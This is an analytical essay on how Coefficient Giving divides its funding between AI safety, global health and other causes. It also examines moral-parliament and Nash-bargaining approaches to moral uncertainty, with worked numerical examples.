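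Technical AI safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. If the two sets of figures use the same boundaries, the rest of the AI budget rose from $122 million to $194 million. Coefficient Giving explains that more capable AI had made experimental safety research easier, so the main shortages were now money and talent. Its technical team responded with an open call for proposals and a faster approval process.

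In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September that giving was on track to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million to the area in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

The 2026 figures for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell add up to more than $2.15 billion, but Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion. In the same interview, Berger says it has already spent more than twice as much as in 2025. The discrepancy may partly arise because commitments often cover several years. For example, the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years. If the other programmes spend the same as in 2025, AI and GiveWell will each get a little under 40% of the year's commitments.

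### Why GiveWell got $1 billion

GiveWell's share was much smaller in the original plan for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes the $175 million as a little over 10% of expected giving. It also refers to the 2018 remarks about straightforward charity, so the old 10% seems to have remained a rough guide. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an almost sixfold increase. For comparison, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its total grants for 2025, from all donors, as $418 million.

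The increase is mainly a decision about timing, rather than about which worldview is right. Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the next few years, both from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and from other donors. The best health projects run out as funding rises, so if that money is coming, a dollar saves more lives now than it will later. Early money also gives charities time to hire and expand. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it rates future funding as just as likely to be low or zero as to be much larger than anticipated.

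Beliefs about AI also led Coefficient Giving to speed up its health spending, though it treats them as a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less charity later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

Within global health, Coefficient Giving does use a common scale. It lowered its minimum for grants from about 2,000 to about 1,000, where 1,000 means that each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets this minimum if it adds a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, 1,000 is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's minimum was 6, so it was rejecting projects that were better than the weakest ones Coefficient Giving would now fund. Moving money to GiveWell would do more good until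 the two minimums were equal.

The conversion involved much guesswork. When researchers at both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. GiveWell is more sceptical of policy and research grants that will probably fail but might have very large benefits. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both organisations' views and raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6. Together with a correction for how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, this made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before. The disagreement about how far to trust speculative evidence could have justified separate buckets, but Coefficient Giving included it in the conversion factor instead.

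Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing portfolio, disagree about whether worldview diversification should still play a role. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants deserve some extra support as a modest form of it. Reid thinks the comparison of minimums already accounts for their advantages. He is right if the factor of 1.6 fully reflects the doubts about speculative grants, because extra support would then count those doubts twice. But averaging two teams' estimates is a crude way to handle a disagreement about method, and someone who distrusts all such estimates has a reason to want some money allocated without them.

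None of these announcements includes a similar exchange rate between AI safety and bed nets, and one can't be inferred from the annual budget. GiveWell's planned share of 2026 giving rose from about 10% to nearly 40% in seven months, mostly because of a forecast about other donors' money, so neither figure is a reliable measure of Coefficient Giving's credence in a human-centred worldview. Moving money between years in this way partly answers Sempere's objection to fixed annual shares.

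### Scarce money and scarce staff

AI and global health are both growing, but they still compete for funding. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The competition was easier to see in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* listed a review of the allocation between portfolios among the year's plans. In its review of 2023, Coefficient Giving (2024) linked a chaotic economic environment to a change in its priorities and an expansion of its work on catastrophic risks. The minimum standard for global health grants rose to about 2,100 that year, excluding projects that might have been funded under the old one. Coefficient Giving attributes the rise partly to falling assets and shifting allocations.

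Berger now wants staff to think less about such trade-offs. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, which means moving money until the last dollar does equal good wherever it is spent. But he writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that many of its best grants far exceeded its minimum standard and became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. He expects more of this work as budgets grow. He also warns that a funder working this way, with its own grand strategy, may start to treat grantees as subcontractors. The older approach was more open to other people's plans, since any project that met the standard could get money.

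Karnofsky's argument from diminishing returns assumes that opportunities already exist and that a funder buys them in order of quality. If staff have to create the opportunities, a worldview's share of their time may matter as much as its share of the money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what its AI and biosecurity team can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

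Global health has an advantage because GiveWell can take a very large sum without much work by Coefficient Giving's own staff. Coefficient Giving lists this among its reasons for the $1 billion. An organisation that wants to spend quickly will therefore tend to put more into global health than its credences alone would suggest.

### Diversification inside the AI budget

Berger also describes the AI giving as diversified. He writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its bets and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". Spreading bets and funding robust work are different policies. Suppose AI is equally likely to become transformative in 2028 or 2045, and a funder can afford two grants. An emergency plan does 10 units of good if the date is 2028 and none if it is 2045, while a long training programme does the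 reverse. A project that tracks AI progress does 4 units either way. A funder that spreads its bets pays for the plan and the programme and gets 10 units in either case, while one that insists on robust grants pays for two tracking projects and gets 8.

In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, Tuna names three strands of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work: making it easier to see what advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people. Much of this would be useful on a wide range of timelines. But the separate team planning for AI to arrive within a few years will presumably fund projects that look wasteful if it takes 20 years.

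Coefficient Giving also makes large, concentrated bets. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will scale up work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This research could succeed but come too late to help if AI develops quickly. Coefficient Giving must therefore judge at least some grants by their expected value and not by whether they would help in every future.

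Coefficient Giving divides money between moral worldviews when it decides how much to spend on AI at all, not through either of these policies. Once the AI team has its budget, an AI grant doesn't have to appeal to someone who cares most about hens, or to someone who thinks that only present people count. By "robustly good", Berger means good across different possible futures, not across moral views, so the standard doesn't require every moral view to agree.

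### Who decides

Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna and Moskovitz rely on advice from Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Tuna, the largest donor, also chairs it. The two have given more than $5 billion in total, according to the Stanford PACS interview.

A typical AI or biosecurity grant requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Larger allocations are decided at a higher level. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving's board approved the original 2026 allocation to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures later decided jointly to increase it to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and says that Coefficient Giving now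 defers more to that preference.

For years, the people with the most influence over the budget were not fully convinced about AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she cared most about global health and did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI safety. She relied on their judgment and came to share their concern as AI advanced. Berger, who worked on global health for most of his career at the organisation, was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By the time they changed their minds, Coefficient Giving had funded AI safety for a decade and could expand that work quickly. This is good evidence that worldview diversification can work as Karnofsky hoped.

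Some other causes lost funding. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not expand into new areas in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, or less than about $30 million on the 2024 figures, and no focus area lost as much as 10%. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

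The donor explained that each new cause, however small, takes up its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It said the cuts did not reflect the value of the work and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. Under a policy that divides money among worldviews by credibility, a worldview should lose money when it becomes less credible. In this case, some causes lost money even though the donor said, in effect, that its opinion of them had not changed.

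The cuts also affected some moral views more than the small percentages suggest. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Someone who thinks the suffering of digital minds could be among the most important issues AI raises would see Good Ventures decline to fund this research, even though AI safety as a whole kept more than 90% of its budget.

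In the imagined agreement behind a veil of ignorance, each worldview has a representative who could complain if the others broke the deal. At Coefficient Giving, however, the money belongs to the donors, and a worldview keeps its share only while they are willing to fund it. A proposal that relies on Good Ventures' money has to satisfy both the staff who recommend it and the donors, so either group can stop it. For unusual causes, this works a little like a unanimity screen, with the two groups in place of the moral theories.

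### Money from other donors

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the funds in 2024 and about a fifth, or more than $200 million, in 2025. Some contribute to a pooled fund with a fixed purpose, such as the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which raised $104 million from Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others to fight lead poisoning over four years. Others pick individual grants. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who chooses among its recommendations in AI safety and farm animal welfare, and so divides money between worldviews on a small scale.

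As such money grows, the overall totals become a weaker guide to what Coefficient Giving believes. Berger wrote in 2025 that the organisation was no longer a single funder making decisions from the top, and that the distribution of its grants increasingly reflected what its various donors wanted. If ten new donors give only to AI work, AI's share rises even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has changed their mind.

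The organisation could cancel out that effect, but only by undermining what its donors intended. Suppose it wants to spend $400 million of a $1 billion budget on AI, and a new donor offers another $100 million for AI only. If it then moves $100 million of Good Ventures' money from AI to bed nets, AI still gets $400 million and the new donor has in effect paid for nets. If it leaves Good Ventures' money where it is, the new donor gets what she wanted, but AI's share rises from 40% to about 45%. Berger says the organisation would do its donors a disservice by treating their money as interchangeable. He also says it has no clear principles yet for handling the problem, beyond telling donors about the risk and any safeguards.

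Coefficient Giving wants the global health field to depend less on any single funder, itself included. Having several donors protects a cause if one leaves, but not if they all lose money or interest at the same time. Smith reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new giving. If these are the volatile assets behind Coefficient Giving's global health forecasts, a crash in AI shares would hurt the budgets for both global health and AI safety, however the money was divided between them.

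Coefficient Giving also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as part of its charitable work. In October 2026 it announced that it would normally donate any shares it receives from these investments directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it keeps no financial interest in the companies. An investment meant to reduce catastrophic risk will therefore also pay for malaria nets if the company becomes valuable.

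## The moral parliament of Bostrom, Newberry and Ord

Open Philanthropy's idea of treating worldviews as agents who share a budget and make deals resembles an older proposal in philosophy. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) described the moral parliament, a model he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does whatever they decide.

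Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that people ought to pursue their own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians can trade their influence on minor questions for something they consider extremely important. Such a person might donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

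Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor, which we don't think is literally and exactly correct", and admitted it was "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of the missing details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, which presents the parliament as a family of methods and tentatively recommends one voting rule.

### Majorities and lotteries

If the option with the most votes wins, a theory with 51% credence wins every vote. Its 51 delegates out of 100 have no reason to bargain with the other 49, so the person might as well follow her favourite theory.

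Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting instead. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Suppose a funder with one grant to make has 70% credence in a theory that scores grant A at 10, grant B at 0 and grant C at 6, and 30% in a theory that scores A at 0, B at 10 and C at 6. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the majority expects a score of 7 and the minority expects 3. If one delegate from each side then agrees to switch to C, each side gives up a 1% chance of getting 10, worth 0.1, and gains a 2% chance of getting 6, worth 0.12. Since both sides gain, they can repeat the same swap until nobody votes for B. C then has 60 votes and A has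 40, and the expected scores have risen to 7.6 and 3.6.

Under ordinary majority voting, the larger group would have chosen A. A funder who maximised expected choiceworthiness would also choose A, if the two theories' scores share a scale, because A averages 7 and C averages 6. The funder would choose C only if its credence in each theory was between 40% and 60%. Newberry and Ord think this counts against averaging, which tends to favour extreme options over compromises.

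With a real lottery, a funder with 2% credence in a theory that favours building AI as fast as possible might have a 1 in 50 chance of spending its money on that. Bostrom avoids this risk with a trick that Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. In the example, the funder makes grant C. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice that there was no lottery, but the funder can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe.

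*Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes actually drawing lots. Someone with 20% credence in Kantianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism would follow each theory in that share of cases, chosen at random. This gives even an isolated theory some influence in the long run, but the person will sometimes act on a theory she thinks is very probably false. Bostrom's parliament doesn't draw lots, and a theory with little credence affects decisions only if its delegates can make a deal.

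Even a deal may not help the minority. If the credences in the example were 90% and 10%, the same swaps would leave C with 20 votes and A with 80. The minority's delegates would think they had raised their expected score from 1 to 1.2, but A would win and they would get nothing. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, one user gave the simplest case, a yes-or-no question with no compromise available, where a small minority always loses without knowing it had no chance. Bostrom's trick makes delegates calculate as if there were no 50% threshold, but the threshold still applies when the funder counts the votes.

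### Trading one decision for another

Minority delegations do better when the parliament decides several questions together. Suppose the funder has 70% credence in a theory that values future generations and 30% in a suffering-focused one, and has two grants to make. One will go either to an alignment lab or to a group that evaluates AI systems. The other will go either to a policy fellowship or to a study of whether AI systems can suffer. The table shows which option each delegation prefers for each grant and how much it gains if that option is chosen, measured on its own theory's scale.

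| | Lab or evaluators | Fellowship or study |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations (70 delegates) | Lab, by 10 | Fellowship, by 2 |
| Suffering-focused (30 delegates) | Evaluators, by 2 | Study, by 10 |

Without a trade, the larger delegation has a 70% chance of winning each vote and expects 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The smaller one expects 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. If the smaller delegation votes for the lab and the larger one votes for the study, each gets 10 for certain. Both accept this trade, and both motions pass unanimously. If the delegates had known that the option with the most votes would win, the larger delegation would have taken both grants and scored 12.

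Nobody had to compare a point on one theory's scale with a point on the other's. If the suffering-focused scores were a million times higher, the smaller delegation would be choosing between 3.6 million and 10 million, and it would make the same deal. This is why Newberry and Ord think the parliament escapes fanaticism. A theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, who can choose how to use their votes but can't get more by insisting that everything is enormously important. The earlier funder who was 99% sure that only existing people count would give one delegate in a hundred to the view that future lives count too, instead of letting that view determine where $50 million goes.

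The protection against fanaticism also makes the parliament insensitive to stakes when there is nothing to trade. The LessWrong discussion opens with a single choice between two options. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory, but a tiny bit better under another that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing else to trade and no compromise to propose, so the parliament picks A, just as someone following her favourite theory would. One user suggested adding dummy bills that the delegates believe are real, so that those who care most about the choice have something to give up. Another suggested that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Newberry and Ord claim only that their parliament is "somewhat" sensitive to stakes, which seems right.

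### Other methods as parliaments

Newberry and Ord argue that the older methods for handling moral uncertainty are also parliaments, with different rules. They illustrate the methods with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters. Since the pie would benefit her most and the curry least, this theory permits only the pie. She has 30% credence in a theory that counts the welfare of vertebrates but not of clams, so it permits only the linguine. She has 10% credence in a theory that counts the welfare of all animals, so it permits only the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry.

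| Method | Parliamentary rules | Kira's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite theory | The largest party decides everything | Pork pie |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Delegates approve every option that their theory permits, and the most approvals win | Linguine (50%) |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Delegates score every option honestly, and the highest total wins | Probably the curry |
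| Newberry and Ord's parliament | Delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and the most votes win | The curry, in their judgment |

Seeing the methods as parliaments makes some faults easier to spot. For example, few people would want a parliament that gives the largest party absolute power even if it holds only 40% of the seats. It also makes it clear that even methods that look like plain arithmetic, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, require a choice of voting rule. Delegates might score options on a common scale, or each might have to give her worst option 0 and her best 1.

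Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win in their own parliament because no delegation strongly objects to it, though they admit that the example isn't detailed enough for a formal verdict. Their prediction is doubtful if the dinner is the only decision. The curry is the worst option for the 40 human-welfare delegates, so voting for it can only hurt them. The 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates prefer the linguine, and the ten delegates who speak for all animals already back the curry and have nothing to trade for more votes. For the curry to win, delegates would have to trade votes on other meals, or the parliament would need a rule that gives strong objections extra weight.

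### Who sets the agenda

The outcome for the two grants above depends on the agenda. If the parliament considers them in separate sessions, the suffering-focused delegates have nothing to trade and lose both votes. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide whether the study gets money. Bostrom acknowledged in a comment that he and Ord hadn't defined a rule for setting the agenda.

Newberry and Ord reply that a person should use common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. They add that other approaches to moral uncertainty also take the decision as given. The second point is a weaker defence than it looks, because considering two unrelated grants together rather than separately can change a parliament's result, while averaging scores on a common scale gives the same advice either way.

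Common sense may also not be enough to decide how wide the agenda should be. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a LessWrong post, describes a total utilitarian who reasons that she should have traded away her influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, and so should act as if she had made that trade. If a parliament's agenda included such a deal, total utilitarians might have no say over any real budget. This case is extreme, but it resembles the "fairness agreements" that Open Philanthropy found hard to identify.

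### How to divide theories into delegations

Newberry and Ord say that because delegates vote as individuals, the parliament avoids the problem Sophie had when she split utilitarianism in two. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they sit as one party or as ten parties of nine, as long as they agree about the choice at hand.

If the ten parties disagree even slightly, the imaginary lottery can lead the parliament to choose a project that 90% of its delegates consider disastrous. Suppose each party has nine delegates and prefers its own version of a safety grant, but would be almost as happy with any of the others. All ten parties think a rival project would be a disaster, but another theory has ten delegates who want it. In a real lottery, the rival project would have a 10% chance however the other 90 delegates divided their votes among the versions, so they have no strong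 reason to unite behind one. Each version gets nine votes, and the rival project wins with ten.

A user in the LessWrong discussion suggested holding only votes between two options, or letting delegates approve as many options as they like. Approval voting would solve this case, since the 90 delegates could approve every version of the safety grant. Two-way votes would also defeat the rival project, but they are vulnerable to the cycles described below. Formal bargaining models can also avoid part of the problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use one in which splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference.

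### What counts as a fair bargain

Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord specify how the delegates bargain, which can determine the outcome. Suppose the credences in the example with two grants are 90% and 10%. The ten suffering-focused delegates offer to vote for the lab, and in return some of the other 90 vote for the study. If delegates care about expected scores, both sides gain from any deal in which between 3 and 49 votes move to the study. The study needs at least 41 of those votes to win outright, so it would get a grant only if the majority bargained generously.

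Real negotiators also make threats. A delegation could threaten to vote for something terrible unless the others made concessions. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but said that he and Ord had not fully specified what that meant. Lying is easier to deal with, because Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't misrepresent their preferences.

Delegates might also use one vote to abolish later ones. Participants at two workshops on AI theory considered an AI that combines several value systems by voting and is about to build its successor. The value systems that would survive in the successor have a reason to vote for it, even if it leaves the others out. The participants reported finding no voting system that reliably prevented this. Something similar could happen at a foundation if 60% of the delegates voted to hire only staff who shared their views. One reply was that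 all delegates should agree in advance not to support such proposals, although some might prefer to gamble on excluding their opponents first.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the parliament an early and "still-underdeveloped" proposal. Newberry and Ord accept that specifying it fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government, but they regard this as a challenge to overcome and point out that people can use the model before it is fully specified. Imagining a negotiation may be easier than scoring every option on every theory. But someone who relies on her own sense of how delegates would bargain can easily imagine them reaching the result she already wanted.

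### Inconsistent decisions

Newberry and Ord consider inconsistency a major theoretical defect of the parliament. Suppose that three equally probable theories rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two theories prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the parliament's preferences form a cycle. If it chooses between A and B and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C, but if it starts with B and C and then compares the winner with A, it ends up with A.

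Separate decisions can also add up to a result that is bad according to every theory. Suppose a parliament represents three theories and votes on three grants. Each grant does serious harm according to a different theory (−10 points) and slight good according to the other two (+1 point each). If the parliament considers each grant alone, all three pass by two to one. The total is then −8 points under every theory, which is worse than making no grants. If the parliament considers the grants together, every delegation would agree to reject all three.

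But solving this problem everywhere would require one enormous session about every choice the person will ever face. Newberry and Ord concede that this would be "intractably complex" and of little practical use. They reply that some inconsistency may be almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who found in his work on factual uncertainty that every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid to accept a slightly greater risk for a huge gain, or inconsistent in this way. This makes the parliament's inconsistency easier to excuse, but leaves open whether a timid method would be better.

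### Voting on a budget

Kira can't satisfy 40% of her views by ordering a dinner that is 40% pork pie. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. Someone with 10% credence that she should push him can't carry out a tenth of the act. A funder, however, can give a share of the money to the cause that is best according to each theory.

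A funder who follows the parliament would let the delegates vote on whole budgets, such as 100% for AI safety, or 70% for AI safety and 30% for malaria nets. Each delegation will usually prefer a different budget. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, written to accompany software that simulates such parliaments, notes that if the budget with the most votes wins, the result is then usually the same as following the favourite theory. Being able to divide the money doesn't protect smaller delegations if the largest one can win by voting for its ideal budget.

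The imaginary lottery gives delegates a reason to divide the budget. Suppose 70 delegates represent AI safety and 30 represent nets, and each side sees no value in the other's cause. Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does only twice as much good. If so, 70% of the budget does about 90% of the good that all of it would do, and 30% does about 70%. Both sides should therefore vote for a 70/30 split, because it gives the AI delegation a certain 90% of the full benefit instead of a 70% chance of all of it, and the nets delegation a certain 70% instead of a 30% chance.

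On the same curve, any split that gives nets between about 2% and 69% of the money is also better for both sides than the lottery. Splitting the money in proportion to credence is one possible agreement, but nothing in Newberry and Ord's parliament favors it over the others.

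## Nash bargaining between moral theories

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one of the deals that every side would accept, and it is now standard in economics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty. They drop the voting from Bostrom's parliament and imagine the theories bargaining over what a morally uncertain person will do.

### Multiplying the gains

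The Nash bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers reach no deal. A bargainer's gain from an option is the score they give it minus the score they give the disagreement point. The rule excludes any option that gives a bargainer a negative gain, then selects the remaining option with the largest product of gains.

Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that gives two bargainers a gain of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both cases, but their products are 16 and 12, so the Nash bargaining rule selects the even deal.

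Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one bargainer's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the deal.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
- Symmetry: bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement point do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

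The last condition is the most controversial. Some economists think a bargainer who loses her best possible outcome may lower her aspirations and settle for less, even if she was never going to get that outcome. Other bargaining rules replace this condition.

Moral theories differ in credence, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the rule in which each theory's credence becomes the exponent on its gain:

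(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

Suppose the theory that gains 6 in the uneven deal has 75% credence. The uneven deal then scores 6^0.75 × 2^0.25, or about 4.6, which beats the even deal's 4. This version is no longer symmetric when credences are unequal, because a more probable theory is supposed to do better.

Because each theory's credence is the exponent on its gain, splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference. Two copies with 30% credence each contribute gain^0.3 × gain^0.3 = gain^0.6, the same as one theory with 60%.

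The bargainers may also agree on a lottery between options. The lottery's value under each theory is its average result, which excludes theories that don't handle risk by averaging, such as one under which only the worst possible outcome matters. Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

### What happens without a deal

When a company and a union negotiate, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories can't go on strike, and there is no fact about what they would do if their imaginary talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities:

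- Random dictator: a lottery picks one theory, each with a chance equal to its credence, and the person does what that theory ranks highest.
- Anti-utopia: each theory gets the lowest score that it gives to any available option. No single option has to be this bad for everyone.
- Do nothing: the person takes no action.

The choice can greatly change the result. Consider the earlier funder with one grant to make. Grants A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 under a theory with 70% credence, and 0, 10 and 6 under a theory with 30%. Suppose also that grant A is harmful according to the second theory, and that leaving the money unspent scores 4 under that theory and 0 under the first.

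| Disagreement point | Scores without a deal | Nash bargaining solution | Scores with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 0 and 0 | 75% chance of C, 25% of A | 7 and 4.5 |
| Random dictator | 7 and 3 | 57.5% chance of C, 42.5% of A | 7.7 and 3.45 |
| Do nothing | 0 and 4 | C for certain | 6 and 6 |

A theory that loses little if there is no deal has a stronger bargaining position. The minority theory does best when the alternative to a deal is doing nothing, because it then gets 4 points without a deal and the majority theory gets none.

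Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point also brings back much of the unanimity screen. The Nash rule excludes anything that a theory scores below the disagreement point, so a single theory could again block any proposal it considers worse than leaving the money unspent. The one difference is that the bargainers can combine grants, so a theory might accept a grant it considers slightly harmful if another grant in the package more than makes up for it. A funder who wants to escape the screen when judging a single grant has good reason to choose one of the other two disagreement points.

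Anti-utopia has a different problem, because a proposal that nobody wants can affect the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only that of humans. The two theories score his four applications as follows:

| | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
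| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease in one area | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has 50% credence in each theory. If the rat experiments are included, the anti-utopia point is −50 under the first theory and 0 under the second. Cash transfers then win, because the product of their gains is 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication. Without the rat experiments, the point is 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with 5 × 9 = 45, while cash transfers have a product of 0. Including the rat experiments therefore affects which of the other applications gets the money, even though Abdullah would never fund them.

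Greaves and Cotton-Barratt solve this by ignoring any option that is no better than some alternative on any theory and worse on at least one, and taking the lowest scores only from the remaining options. This removes the rat experiments, which are never better than the leaflets and are much worse on one theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose between disagreement points by asking which gives sensible advice. Kaczmarek and colleagues object that this allows any disagreement point that makes the bargaining theory's answers look right. They prefer to derive the disagreement point from the idea that each moral theory owns a share of the money.

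### Why higher stakes don't buy influence

Suppose someone multiplies all of theory 1's scores by a positive number *k*. With *u* for a score, *a* for an option, *d* for the disagreement point and *p* for a credence, the product becomes:

(*k u*₁(*a*) − *k u*₁(*d*))^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *u*₂(*d*))^*p*₂

= *k*^*p*₁ × (*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*d*))^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *u*₂(*d*))^*p*₂

The factor *k*^*p*₁ is the same for every option, so the same option still has the largest product. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't change the result either, because subtracting the disagreement point cancels the constant. A funder can therefore use the rule without knowing how a point on one theory's scale compares with a point on another's.

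This gives Nash bargaining some protection against fanaticism. Consider the funder with 1% credence in counting all future lives, who gave her whole $50 million to AI safety when she averaged lives saved. Suppose instead that the theories bargain over the share *s* of the money that goes to AI safety, that each extra dollar to a cause does as much good as the last, and that anti-utopia is the disagreement point. The product is then proportional to *s*^0.01 × (1 − *s*)^0.99, which is largest when *s* is 1%. AI safety gets $500,000, whether the future holds a trillion people or a trillion trillion.

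Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show, however, that a theory with very little credence can still determine the whole decision if failing to agree would be terrible by the other theory's standards and hardly matter by its own. Suppose a funder has 99% credence in a theory that counts lives saved and 1% in a religious theory that counts only conversions. A secular relief charity would save 2,010 lives. A missionary charity would save 2,000 and convert ten people. If the disagreement point is to do nothing, Nash bargaining implies that the funder should give everything to the missionaries, although she is 99% sure that the secular charity, which would save ten more lives, is the better choice. With either of the other two disagreement points, the missionaries would get only a 1% chance of the money.

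Scale invariance also has a drawback. Under Nash bargaining with anti-utopia, Devon should hold a lottery with a 75% chance of the fish curry, matching his credence that fish don't matter. The chance would still be 75% if, on the theory that fish matter, the fish curry were 95 billion points worse than the tofu rather than 95. Many people would expect such a difference to affect the decision, and maximising expected choiceworthiness can take it into account if the theories have a common scale.

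Stakes matter in Nash bargaining when a theory ranks one issue as more important than another, because its representative can then trade concessions on the less important issue for gains on the more important one, as the suffering-focused delegates did in the parliament. If a theory treats every issue as enormously important, the high stakes don't help its representative, because any concession would be a large loss.

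Greaves points out another difficulty in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. The rule becomes almost useless if a person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory's gain is zero whatever happens, so every product is zero and no option beats any other. The rule would therefore give no guidance to a funder with 1% credence in the view that nothing matters.

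Leaving such theories out of the bargaining, the obvious fix, creates a sharp jump in influence. A theory that scores two grants equally would have no influence, while one that scores them at 1 and 1.0001 would have the full influence its credence gives it. Because the rule ignores the size of a theory's scores, a faint preference counts as much as a strong one when there is only one decision to make.

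### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

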